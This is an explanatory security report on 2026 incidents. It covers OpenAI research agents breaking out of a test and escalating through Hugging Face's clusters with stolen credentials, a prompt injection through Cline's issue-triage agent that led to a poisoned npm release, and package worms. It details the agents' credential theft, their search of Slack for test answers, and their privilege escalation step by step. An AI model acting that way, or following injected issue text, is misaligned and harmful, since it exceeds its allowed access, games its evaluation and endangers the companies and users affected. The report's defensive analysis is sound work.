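Hugging Face lets people upload datasets and processes them automatically, for example to show their first rows. The agents needed an account to upload a dataset. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, checked that the accounts could write to the platform, and shared the credentials with the other agents. The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. They relayed traffic through one and stored data in another, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI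 Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

OpenAI's agents had tried something similar two months earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes an independent researcher's evidence that the agents took over two users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence found no sign that the attempt succeeded.

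On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset whose settings pointed to files on the worker's own disk. The worker opened the files and returned their contents, including the settings it had received at startup, which contained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The agents had not yet run any of their own code. Hugging Face restricted the outside addresses from which a dataset could load data, but the restriction didn't cover local files, Hatagale explains in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*. A second flaw in the same processing software then let the agents run code, which they eventually did on 41 workers, according to OpenAI.

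The agents got in through the flaws, but Hugging Face's own choices made that access valuable. The workers that opened strangers' files ran in a production cluster, and their settings contained working credentials. That evening, the agents used one of them, a fixed password for an internal database.

### From the worker to the machine

Hugging Face ran the workers on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a node, and each program runs in a pod, a package of one or more containers. Each pod has an identity inside the cluster, called a service account. The node it runs on has a separate identity in Amazon's cloud.

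Hugging Face had not blocked pods from contacting the metadata service, so code on a worker could get the node's cloud credentials. Amazon's version of Kubernetes accepts those credentials as proof that a request comes from the node. Anyone who controlled one program on the node could therefore contact the cluster's control service as the node. After the intrusion, Hugging Face blocked all pods from contacting the metadata service.

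The node's identity alone gave little access. OpenAI reports that one agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained it and could read details of that node and its pod, but the cluster denied the agent's requests to list resources more widely or read stored secrets.

The research model's agents got further by requesting tokens for a storage driver, the program that attaches disks to pods. Kubernetes has a documented way to request tokens because a node has to supply them to its pods. The cluster issued the agents tokens that lasted 24 hours. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out that the agents requested these tokens rather than stealing them.

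The storage driver's account had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The agents used it to create privileged pods on eleven nodes, each with the node's whole disk attached, which gave them root on those machines. The programs they left there restarted themselves, so deleting pods would not have been enough to remove the agents.

OpenAI describes a slightly different route to root, in which an agent used a requested token to enter a program that already had high privileges. Both descriptions may be correct because hundreds of agents were at work. Either way, the agents needed tokens for accounts other than the worker's.

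Like the default roles on Google's and Amazon's agent platforms, the driver's role covered far more than the job required. Hugging Face also had no rule that rejected privileged pods. Such a rule would have blocked the pod even though the driver's account had permission to create it. Hugging Face has since tightened the rules on what its clusters will run, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

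### One secret with 136 keys

Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in entries called secrets. Half an hour after gaining root, the agents read a single production secret that held 136 keys. Kubernetes grants access to a secret as a whole, so anyone who takes over a program that needs one of the keys can read all of them.

Encryption did not protect the keys. Amazon encrypts a cluster's stored data by default, which protects it from someone who copies the disk. But the agents requested the secret from the control service, which decrypts a secret for any identity with permission to read it.

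One key in the secret, labelled for Hugging Face's automated build systems, allowed new devices to join the company's private network. The agents used it to enrol a compromised node, and then machines outside the company. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports 181 enrolments, each under a random name and a new address. OpenAI reports that this got the agents past network restrictions on Hugging Face's code repositories. Those restrictions relied on only trusted devices being able to join the network, but the stolen key let the agents' machines join too.

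The agents also found a signing key among the cluster's secrets. Some of Hugging Face's services recognise users and programs by tokens signed with this key. A thief with the key can keep making new tokens, so their access doesn't end when one token expires. One of the agents used the key to make a token and downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account, according to OpenAI.

A signing key doesn't guarantee access to every service. As trackr.live notes, a service can still reject a correctly signed token, for instance because the token names a different service or an identity without the right permissions. Hugging Face established that the forged tokens worked on the services the agents targeted, but not that they worked on all of its services.

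### A credential that several clusters shared

Hugging Face used an internal tool to manage access to its Kubernetes clusters. Connectors linked the clusters to this tool, and several clusters shared one connector credential. Through a configuration error, Hugging Face had also put the connector's account in a built-in Kubernetes group whose members can do anything in a cluster. The secret with 136 keys contained the shared credential.

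Companies often run several clusters partly to contain a break-in, since an administrator of one normally has no rights in another. The shared credential removed that protection. Sharing the credential and giving it broad rights were two mistakes, and neither would have been as harmful on its own. If each cluster had used its own credential, the agents could have gained administrator rights only in the cluster whose credential they found. They could still have contacted the other clusters with a shared credential that carried narrow rights, but they could have done little there.

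According to trackr.live, Hugging Face's timeline shows that the agents held administrator rights on two clusters within one second of each other. OpenAI is a little more cautious, reporting administrator-equivalent rights in one connected cluster and a privileged pod with the machine's disk attached in another. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because anyone who can create such a pod can take full control of the machine it runs on.

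The credential also let the agents list about 54 clusters that the access tool offered as destinations. The list doesn't show that the credential worked on all of them, though Hatagale calls the result administrator access "everywhere".

Hugging Face's timeline gives exact times for the main steps, in UTC.

| Time | What the agents used | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 19:53 | The storage driver's right to create pods | Root on a node, then on eleven |
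| 11 July, 19:59 | A fixed password from the worker's settings | An internal database |
| 11 July, 20:23 | Permission to read the cluster's secrets | A secret with 136 keys |
| 11 July, 21:23 | The network key from that secret | The company's private network |
| 11 July, 22:43 | The shared connector credential | Administrator rights on several clusters |
| 12 July, 23:08 | Credentials for a GitHub integration | Write access to some internal code |

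Less than three hours passed between gaining root on the first node and obtaining the shared credential. OpenAI says the whole escalation, from the first code run on one worker to administrative access across several clusters, took under 13 hours. Hugging Face gives about the same figure.

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* counts twelve steps in the escalation. In ten of them, the agents only read something, such as a settings file or a secret. In the other two, they used something they had already read to create tokens. Delinea sells identity security, so the count suits its business, but it matches the order of events in both companies' accounts.

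### How close the agents came to the build systems

Many other companies use Hugging Face's software, so write access to its code could have led to a supply chain attack. The agents gained some write access late on 12 July, when they used a GitHub integration, a program with its own account on the code host, to obtain a token. The token allowed them to change code and open pull requests (proposals to merge a change) in a small number of internal repositories.

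OpenAI reports that the agents then changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request. They also triggered the repository's automated build workflow to send a signal over the network, as a test of whether the build system would run what they gave it. Hatagale writes that they were working towards a change that would read the build machine's token. Such a token can publish software if its permissions allow it.

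They failed because a policy on what the build system may execute stopped the malicious edits to the build scripts, according to trackr.live. The check applied when the code was about to run, so it didn't matter that the pull request came from an integration that Hugging Face trusted. OpenAI reports no merge, release or production deployment from the pull request, and the branch with the change no longer exists.

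Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of a changed repository and a deleted branch, but the review probably describes what remained afterwards. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly warns that "no unauthorized package shipped" does not mean that no write access existed. In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face said that the software supply chain was clean but did not mention that the agents had been able to change code.

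Permissions in Amazon's cloud restricted the agents more effectively than those in the clusters. On 12 July, the agents spent more than seven hours trying to use Amazon credentials to reach databases. Hatagale reports that they sent destructive requests as dry runs, which check whether a request would be allowed without carrying it out. He also reports that Amazon's permission checks refused every real change. He interprets the dry runs as deliberate restraint, but they are weak evidence of that because they are also a way to find out what a stolen credential can do.

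### What they took and what they left unchanged

Hugging Face confirmed that the agents got some of the test answers, in five datasets with solutions to challenges from ExploitGym and CyberGym, an older benchmark from the same research group. It says these datasets were the only customer content the agents reached. The agents also read the internal database but didn't change it, and network records rule out a bulk copy. OpenAI says they also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

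The agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack for information about their test, according to *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation by Swarm traces based on public evidence.

Only 56 of the roughly 17,600 actions, about 0.3%, moved data out. That count is a poor measure of the harm, because one action can copy a file with many credentials in it.

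Some of the stolen material ended up in public. OpenAI reports that agents placed production secrets where other agents could download and decode them. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* describes two public repositories that the agents had used for storage, which the security company found independently. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the repositories held 544 files, of which HiddenLayer retrieved 510. The files include largely intact stolen data and the agents' own tools. They cover only about eight and a half hours, but those hours coincide with the escalation, so outsiders can check part of what the two companies reported.

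If HiddenLayer could collect these files, so could others. Hugging Face cancelled and replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and rebuilt the compromised nodes. It also advised users to replace their access tokens.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents altered public models, public datasets or Spaces, the small web applications that users host on its site. It also found that its published container images and packages matched their expected digests, which are fingerprints computed from a file's contents. This is stronger evidence than finding nothing suspicious in the logs, because a changed package would have a different digest even if the logs had missed the change. However, the comparison is reliable only if the agents did not alter the record of expected digests. No outside investigator had confirmed Hugging Face's findings when it published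 the timeline.

### The same climb inside OpenAI

OpenAI's own research systems had similar weaknesses. Many of its test environments shared one credential for the service that supplied software packages. In late June, agents exploited a flaw in the service to give that credential administrator privileges.

On 19 July, agents from a different model found signing material that earlier agents had left in a part of the service that anyone inside could read. They used it to make an administrator token. From there they gained administrator rights on a Kubernetes cluster that OpenAI ran in a public cloud, and created a privileged pod there, as other agents had done at Hugging Face. They also obtained tokens for a build platform, OpenAI's store of cloud secrets and its cloud identity management system.

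The agents used these tokens to create public entry points to the cloud environment, which may have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says customer data and products were unaffected.

The later agents needed only the leftover key, not a program that had survived from the earlier intrusion. Similarly, a false entry in an AgentCore memory store can influence an agent after its owner has removed the attacker. Removing malicious programs from a machine would have left the key working, so OpenAI would also have had to find the copied key and stop the service from accepting it.

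### What would be the same with a hijacked agent

Suppose the retailer runs its sales agent on its own Kubernetes cluster, beside the online shop, and an attacker gets code into the agent's runtime through a malicious tool. The attacker is then in the same position as OpenAI's agents after their code ran on a worker, regardless of whether the code arrived in a dataset or a tool. Getting further depends on whether the pod can contact the metadata service, what the cluster's other accounts are allowed to do, and which keys are stored together.

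An attacker who can only influence the model might still complete part of such an attack. The first theft at Hugging Face did not require running code, only a program that would open any local file an outsider named. An agent with a file-reading tool that accepts any path could expose its settings, including any passwords in them, in the same way.

The step from the pod to the machine doesn't work on every platform. AgentCore and Vertex AI run agents outside the customer's clusters, so an attacker there can't use a storage driver in the retailer's cluster to gain root. The attacker can still use any credential they find in the agent's settings, and a shared administrator credential works from anywhere that can connect to the cluster.

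The security community has mostly read the case as a set of familiar mistakes. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that exposed service credentials made most of the attack possible and that AI's involvement doesn't change the remedy. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* lists seven steps that would have been familiar in a 2015 security test. This reading is fair for the escalation inside Hugging Face, but less so for the agents' escape, which used a previously unknown flaw.

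The agents did let an attacker try more. Most of their actions led nowhere, but when something failed, they switched methods or returned to earlier leads. A human intruder would need far more time to try thousands of dead ends. A company that leaves an over-broad role in place because an attacker is unlikely to find it takes a greater risk when the attacker can run hundreds of agents at once.

Ordinary deployed agents may behave differently, because OpenAI ran these models with reduced safeguards and had trained the main one for persistence and for working with other agents. OpenAI believes the monitoring in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Nobody tested that claim during the intrusion, and the monitoring would not protect against attackers who run their own models without it.

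## How an agent's access becomes a poisoned release: the Cline case

OpenAI's agents were able to change some of Hugging Face's internal code in July 2026, but they released nothing to its users. Five months earlier, on 17 February, an intruder published a version of Cline's open-source AI coding tool without its maintainers' approval. People and machines downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. The intruder probably got in through an AI agent that sorted problem reports, although that agent had no permission to publish software or change Cline's code.

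### What an attacker has to be able to change

A compromised agent can start a supply chain attack only if it can alter something that other people will run, or reach an identity that can. The retailer's sales agent normally can't do either. A thief who controls it can copy sales figures, but nobody outside the company runs anything the agent writes. But if the retailer also offers a shopping app, and the agent's identity can change the app's code or read the password for releasing it, the thief can get malicious code onto customers' phones.

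| Place | What an attacker can gain by reading | What an attacker can do by writing |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Passwords and keys that developers left in it | Put code into the next release, unless a reviewer notices |
| Build cache (files saved from earlier builds) | Usually little | Run code inside the next job that loads the files |
| Image registry | Software and settings packed into the images | Run code wherever a service next pulls the image |
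| Package registry | Nothing secret, if the packages are public | Run code on the computers of everyone who installs the new version |
| Shared agent templates | The agent's code and any keys in it | Put code or instructions into every agent that developers make from the template |

An attacker can use read access to steal secrets and write access to spread their own code. In the tests on Google's and Amazon's agent platforms, researchers copied container images but didn't replace any, and Google says its controls prevent production images from being replaced. But if one of the exposed secrets is a publishing token, an attacker with only read access can use it to release new versions of the software.

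Malicious code that an agent adds to a project doesn't always reach users, because a person often reviews changes first. Microsoft (2026) describes an attempt on a copy of a large documentation project, where an AI agent handled issues, the public reports and requests filed on GitHub. The attacker couldn't change the project's files, but the agent could propose changes to them. The attacker filed an issue disguised as a request for a diagnostic feature, and the agent prepared a change that hid malicious code in a documentation page. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the code would have stolen site visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to find out which issue texts worked.

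### Agents in build pipelines

Projects on GitHub often test and release their software through automatic workflows. An event such as a new issue or a nightly schedule starts the workflow, and GitHub runs its steps on a temporary machine. Some workflows need credentials, such as a publishing token. An ordinary workflow follows fixed steps, so the wording of an issue shouldn't change what it does.

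Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer a ready-made step that runs an AI agent inside a workflow, for example to review proposed changes or answer issues. In a September 2026 search of GitHub, *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's step, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. On a public project, anyone with a GitHub account can write text that such an agent may read.

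### The agent that sorted Cline's issues

Programmers can use Cline as a code editor extension or run it from the command line. The extension, which had more than five million installs, comes from the online stores VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. The command-line version comes from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that ran Anthropic's model Claude whenever someone opened an issue, to look into the problem and write a first reply. By default, Anthropic's step runs only for people who can change the project's code. Cline turned that restriction off so the agent would answer everyone. It also gave the agent tools for running commands, editing files and using the web.

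The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the problem within days and later described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). The workflow copied the title of each issue into the agent's instructions, so a stranger could instruct the agent through an issue title. Khan tested this on his own copy of the project, with his own API key, using titles that told the agent to install a software package before it started work. Installing a package can run setup code that its author wrote, so the model had no chance to inspect the code before it ran. Claude followed the title's instructions in every attempt.

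An outsider could therefore run code on the temporary machine. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) calls the set-up "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run any command.

### Why limiting the agent's own token did not help

Cline had sensibly restricted the job. The job's GitHub token could read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. The credentials for releasing software were in other jobs, and this job's only valuable secret was the key for calling Anthropic's model. An attacker who took over the agent seemed able to do little more than spend Cline's money on model use.

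But the job could also write to the build cache. GitHub lets a project save the many outside libraries needed to build its software, so that the next run doesn't have to download them again. Any workflow that runs on a project's main branch can read and write the same cache. The restrictions on the job's token didn't block its access to the cache.

The job that released a test version of Cline every night loaded its libraries from that cache. If the attacker's code in the issue job replaced those libraries, the nightly job would run the attacker's code with access to its publishing tokens.

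GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite a saved cache entry, and the issue job's token lacked permission to delete one. But GitHub itself removes the least recently used entries when a project's cache grows beyond 10 gigabytes. An attacker could fill the cache with useless data until GitHub removed the real libraries, then save altered ones under the same names. Until November 2025, GitHub removed entries only once every 24 hours. It then began removing them as soon as the cache passed the limit, which made the attack possible within a single run. Cline added its agent a month later.

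Willison (2026) writes in *Clinejection*, a commentary on Khan's work, that the two jobs saved their libraries under the same name. Khan and Rizwan explain that the issue job didn't need to use caching for the attack to work. Removing a caching step from that job would therefore not have prevented the attack. The nightly job had to stop loading files that a less trusted job could write.

An administrator reviewing the agent's token would have found little wrong with it, because the weakness was in another job. The settings file that PentestGPT's worker could change was the same kind of weakness.

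### Nightly tokens that could publish production releases

Cline had also tried to protect its main releases. The production release job didn't load files from the cache, and a maintainer had to approve each run. Only the nightly job was exposed, which might have seemed to limit an attack to people using test versions.

The tokens removed that protection, because all three in the nightly job could release production software. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX issue publishing tokens for a publisher rather than a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same publisher name. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline published the nightly and production versions of its command-line program as the same package.

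The approval rule didn't help either, because it applied only to Cline's workflow. Anyone with a publishing token can send a new version to the registry from any computer, without starting the workflow or asking a maintainer. Khan recommended publishing the nightly versions under separate names and with separate accounts, so that a stolen nightly token could affect only those versions.

### Five weeks without a reply, and the wrong token

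Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by e-mail. He wrote to Cline again on 8 January and 7 February, and messaged its chief executive on 18 January. He received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February.

Cline removed the agent's workflow within 30 minutes. It also stopped its release jobs from using the cache and started to replace its credentials. The next day, Khan received an anonymous e-mail from someone who claimed to have Cline's npm and OpenVSX credentials and said they still worked. Khan forwarded the information to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens.

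That was wrong about npm, because Cline's staff had deleted a different token and left the exposed one active. Rizwan explains that they checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed none, not even the exposed one. They could have found the mistake by testing whether npm still accepted the exposed token, and Cline now requires this kind of test. The anonymous sender was right about npm, but wrong about OpenVSX if, as Rizwan says, Cline had replaced that token on 9 February.

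### Version 2.3.0

At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the only change was an instruction, added to the file that describes the package, to install a second program called OpenClaw. Cline itself was unchanged, so users would have noticed no difference in how it worked.

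Cline published a clean version at 19:23 UTC and seven minutes later marked 2.3.0 as a version to avoid. It also revoked the right token. The bad version had been available for about eight hours.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Automated build systems download packages too, so this isn't a count of people. A report by the security company Socket, included in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, gives the package's normal traffic as around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. The attacker therefore didn't have to persuade anyone to install the bad version, because ordinary demand for Cline was enough.

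#### How harmful the release was

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on a person's computer and can be given broad access to that computer's files and commands. Cline says it is legitimate software that poses no security risk. Likhith, of the security company StepSecurity, says installing it secretly is dangerous because its background program, the gateway, could give an attacker lasting access. He also points to a serious flaw in older versions.

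The danger in this case was probably small. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs as saying that the installation did not set up or start the gateway. The attacker's instruction also fetched the latest version of OpenClaw, which should have included the fix for the flaw that Likhith describes. Microsoft's security researchers saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

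The official advisory rates the incident as low severity, based on what version 2.3.0 did. The security researcher Michael Bargury thinks it should have the highest rating because of what someone who could publish as Cline might have done. The same method could have installed a program that steals passwords. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) adds that the extension posed a much larger risk, because it had millions of users and many received updates automatically.

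Cline checked every release across its distribution channels from 21 December to 17 February and found no other unauthorised version. It compared each file in the npm packages from the original exposure period against the source code. No outside investigator has published a similar check.

#### A safer method beside an old token

Likhith says all earlier legitimate releases of the package had used trusted publishing. With this method, the registry accepts a release only after a particular build job proves its identity, so the project doesn't need to store a long-lived token. Rizwan, however, lists the move to trusted publishing among the changes Cline made after the incident.

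Both may be partly right. Cline may already have used trusted publishing for its main releases while npm still accepted the old token. Plate's advice fits that explanation, since he tells maintainers to turn on trusted publishing and also turn off publishing with traditional tokens. As long as the registry accepts both methods, a thief with a working token can still publish.

### How the attacker got the token

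Khan showed on his own copy of the project that a stranger's issue title could make the agent run code. He didn't test the attack on Cline's repository, and he doesn't report running the later steps on his copy. He worked those out from Cline's public workflow files and from his experience writing Cacheract, a tool that replaces cached files in this way, and using the technique successfully in other projects.

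The evidence that someone else attacked Cline itself comes mainly from Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). He used an archive of public GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from 28 January. Its title closely followed one of Khan's tests, which had been visible in a public practice repository. The name of the account that opened it differed by one letter from that of GitHub's own automation. The account closed the issue five minutes later and changed the title to "user error".

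Khan had seen strange failures in Cline's nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February. They matched a trace that Cacheract leaves when it doesn't work properly. He called the issue agent the most obvious way in, but said he couldn't be sure.

| Step | What supports it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title makes the agent run code | Khan's tests on a copy | Nothing for the copy; no public log from Cline's own job |
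| Someone tries this on Cline | The archived issue of 28 January | Proof that the attempt worked |
| The attacker alters the shared cache | The failed nightly jobs | Proof that the altered files came from the issue agent |
| The nightly job exposes its tokens | The anonymous e-mail, and the use of the npm token on 17 February | A record of the theft |
| The same person publishes version 2.3.0 | The order of events | Any direct link between the issue and the release |

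Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the cache, but cites no log of anyone doing so. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief took the token. The route through the agent is still the best explanation, because it accounts for the copied title and the failed jobs, and because the stolen token was one of the three in the nightly job.

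Bargury is more certain than this evidence allows. He attributes with high confidence both the theft and the release to the account that opened the issue. But his working notes, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), list as an open question whether a third person obtained the stolen tokens and published the release. He also dates the theft to 03:51 UTC on 28 January, when the issue appeared. The nightly job ran at about 02:00 UTC, so an attack through the cache couldn't have produced tokens before the following night.

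Whether Khan was right to publish depends partly on when the thief took the token. If they took it through the agent, they must have done so before Cline removed the vulnerable workflow, probably while Cline was leaving Khan's reports unanswered. Snyk writes that someone exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure, which suggests that he gave the attacker the idea, but Cline had already removed the workflow by then. The attacker may still have learned the method from Khan's public practice repository.

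Bargury thinks the intruder was a researcher looking for flaws to report, partly because the same account had tested a repository that the software company New Relic set up for that purpose. The harmless payload fits this explanation. But a researcher would not normally demonstrate a flaw by installing software on strangers' computers, and nobody has identified the intruder.

### How common the pattern is

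The general danger was public before Cline added its agent. BeyondMachines' advisory *PromptPwnd* (6 December 2025) warned about agents in build pipelines that read text from strangers and hold powerful credentials. It summarised work by the security company Aikido, which had found this weakness in the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI agent.

Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes Aikido's test of an agent that Google used to sort issues, as Cline later did. The agent could run only a few commands, mostly for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, but its job held a key for Google's models, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token with write access. In a private copy of the repository with test credentials, Aikido submitted an issue that contained hidden instructions, and the agent wrote credentials into the text of the issue. In a public repository, any visitor could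 have read them. Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido's report.

Google restricted what the agent could run but gave its job powerful credentials, and removing those credentials would have prevented most of the harm. Cline did nearly the opposite, keeping its release credentials out of the agent's job but letting the agent run anything. The attacker could then use the cache to reach a job that had those credentials.

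Aikido, which sells a product that searches for the problem, says the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies. It acknowledges that it has confirmed a way to exploit only some of the workflows.

#### Weak workflows in public projects

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured the problem more broadly in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. They built a program that traces whether a stranger's text can reach an agent's instructions and then affect what the agent or a later step does. They ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519, and they judged 496 of them exploitable, about 3.7% of the total. They were the first to find 343 of these.

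The 3.7% figure measures how many such projects give an attacker a way in, not how many could suffer a poisoned release. In one of the examples, OpenAI's repository for its coding agent Codex, a stranger's text could influence which labels an issue received, and a wrong label is only a nuisance. The researchers also left ordinary cache poisoning out of their study, so the figure doesn't measure how far an attacker could get afterwards. Cline's case shows that an agent's listed permissions are a poor guide to that.

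#### Tests on working pipelines

Isbarov and colleagues attacked agents in real GitHub workflows, using temporary repositories they had created. They tried eleven types of attack on five workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. At least one serious attack worked against each provider. For Google's agent, the researchers had altered the event that starts the workflow so that a stranger's proposed change would run with access to the project's secrets.

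Their most worrying attacks used the instruction files that coding agents look for in a project, which maintainers write to tell the agents how to behave. A stranger can include such a file in a proposed change, and the agent reviewing the change may load it as if the maintainer had written it. The stranger's text then carries more authority than an issue title, and models are less likely to resist it.

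Isbarov and colleagues also compared live results with three widely used tests that simulate an agent's tools. Of 69 ways to attack, 14 worked in the live workflows, and the other 55 failed, many because of network limits or other barriers. The best simulation missed 10 of the 14 successful attacks, and the other two missed all of them. One reason is that GitHub's standard step for copying a project's code onto the machine leaves the job's token in a settings file. The simulated machines had no such file, so an agent that followed the attacker's instructions found nothing to steal. A company that relies on simulated tests could therefore conclude that its agent is safe when it isn't.

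#### An agent that only reads

After the incident, Cline said that any future agent of this kind would have read-only access and no ability to run commands, much as Khan had recommended. These limits would have stopped the attack on the cache, which needed code to run on the machine, but they wouldn't have protected every secret.

In April 2026, Microsoft's researchers found that Anthropic's workflow step hid secrets from the commands an agent ran but not from its file-reading tool, so an attacker's instructions could get the agent to read the key for Anthropic's models from the running program's memory. The researchers also got past the model's safeguards against revealing a key and GitHub's automatic scan for leaked keys. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by blocking access to the files involved. The key would have given access to Anthropic's service,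 not to anyone's releases, but a job that kept a publishing token in the same place could have exposed the token too.

Finding these weaknesses doesn't guarantee that anyone repairs them. Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of the previously unknown cases when they contacted maintainers. They had received 26 replies by the time they wrote their paper, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the problems.

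## How poisoned packages reach further agents and cloud accounts

The poisoned version of Cline's program installed an unwanted agent but stole nothing. In larger attacks in 2026, malicious packages searched each machine for credentials, which attackers used to poison more packages or enter cloud accounts.

### From one installation to the next

A software package usually depends on other packages, which the computer downloads automatically. If the retailer's developer installs one trusted library, dozens of others may come with it. On npm, a package can run setup code during installation, so the developer may run malicious code from a package they have never heard of.

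That code can take whatever credentials it finds. A developer's laptop often holds passwords for a cloud account and a code host, and perhaps a publishing token if the developer maintains packages. A build server holds the credentials its jobs use to test and release software. An agent's runtime can hold the token for its execution identity and any keys the agent uses.

With a publishing token, an attacker can release poisoned versions of the packages the victim maintains, and the people who install them are then compromised in the same way. Cloud credentials give access to storage, secrets and clusters, where the attacker may find more publishing tokens. A worm is a program that carries out these steps by itself.

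### When an outbreak grows

An outbreak grows if each poisoned package leads, on average, to more than one other poisoned package. That average is roughly the number of machines that install the package before the registry removes it, multiplied by the share of those machines with a credential that can publish packages, and by the number of clean packages each such credential covers. The figures below are invented.

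| Case | Machines that install it | Share that can publish | Packages per credential | New poisoned packages for each old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 1% | 3 | 3 |
| Faster removal | 25 | 1% | 3 | 0.75 |
| Fewer credentials that can publish | 100 | 0.2% | 3 | 0.6 |
| Faster removal, but larger accounts | 25 | 1% | 30 | 7.5 |

With faster removal, ten poisoned packages would lead to about 30 more before the outbreak died out. But if each maintainer looks after many packages, even fast removal wouldn't be enough to stop it.

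In a real outbreak, several machines may hold credentials for the same packages, so a worm gradually runs out of new ones to poison. Attackers can also keep a stolen credential and use it weeks after the registry has removed the poisoned package. Security companies have counted the packages in the 2026 outbreaks, but they don't appear to have measured how many victims could publish, so nobody can work out the average for a real outbreak.

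### The LiteLLM gateway

The attack on LiteLLM followed this loop once. On 24 March 2026, someone published two malicious versions of the gateway's package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens, login keys for other machines, and environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Companies often pass a gateway its providers' API keys through environment variables, so one infected gateway could expose them all.

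The company behind LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that its build system ran. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), a group known as TeamPCP got the maintainer's PyPI credentials through an earlier compromise of Trivy. The attacker then apparently uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process.

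LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, whereas Snyk says about three hours. Snyk also says LiteLLM normally gets roughly 3.4 million downloads a day. At that rate, there would be about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes, or 425,000 in three hours. Far fewer machines were probably infected, because build systems download the same package repeatedly and many projects pin their dependencies to exact versions.

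Pinned dependencies protected customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image. Others may have received the malicious code without choosing to install LiteLLM, because AI agent frameworks and MCP servers can include it as an unpinned dependency. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, warned in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the code also spread beyond the first machine to Kubernetes clusters.

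LiteLLM (2026) reports that the company later checked its last 20 versions and found no other sign of compromise, and that the security firm Veria Labs independently reviewed the result.

### Mini Shai-Hulud

Worms had already spread through npm in 2025. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 poisoned packages in that November's outbreak, with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads. Mini Shai-Hulud, which security companies attribute to TeamPCP, followed in 2026.

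Its largest early wave began on 11 May with TanStack, a popular family of libraries for building web applications. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). As at Cline, the attacker poisoned a build cache. But instead of stealing a stored npm token, they took a short-lived credential from the memory of a running job, according to traeai's *Postmortem* (2026), a summary of TanStack's own account. Trusted publishing can't protect a project when malicious code is running inside the job that npm trusts.

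The worm spread to packages from the AI company Mistral AI, the automation company UiPath and others. According to figures from the security company OX Security, cited by The Hacker News (2026), it affected more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI with over 518 million cumulative downloads, and at least 400 GitHub repositories contained stolen credentials. The download figure reflects how popular the packages were, not how many machines the worm infected.

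Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) reported the next day that the worm seemed to be slowing down. According to the news site devtake, people could still download the malicious files for hours because npm's rules prevented TanStack from withdrawing versions that other packages depended on.

#### What two victims lost

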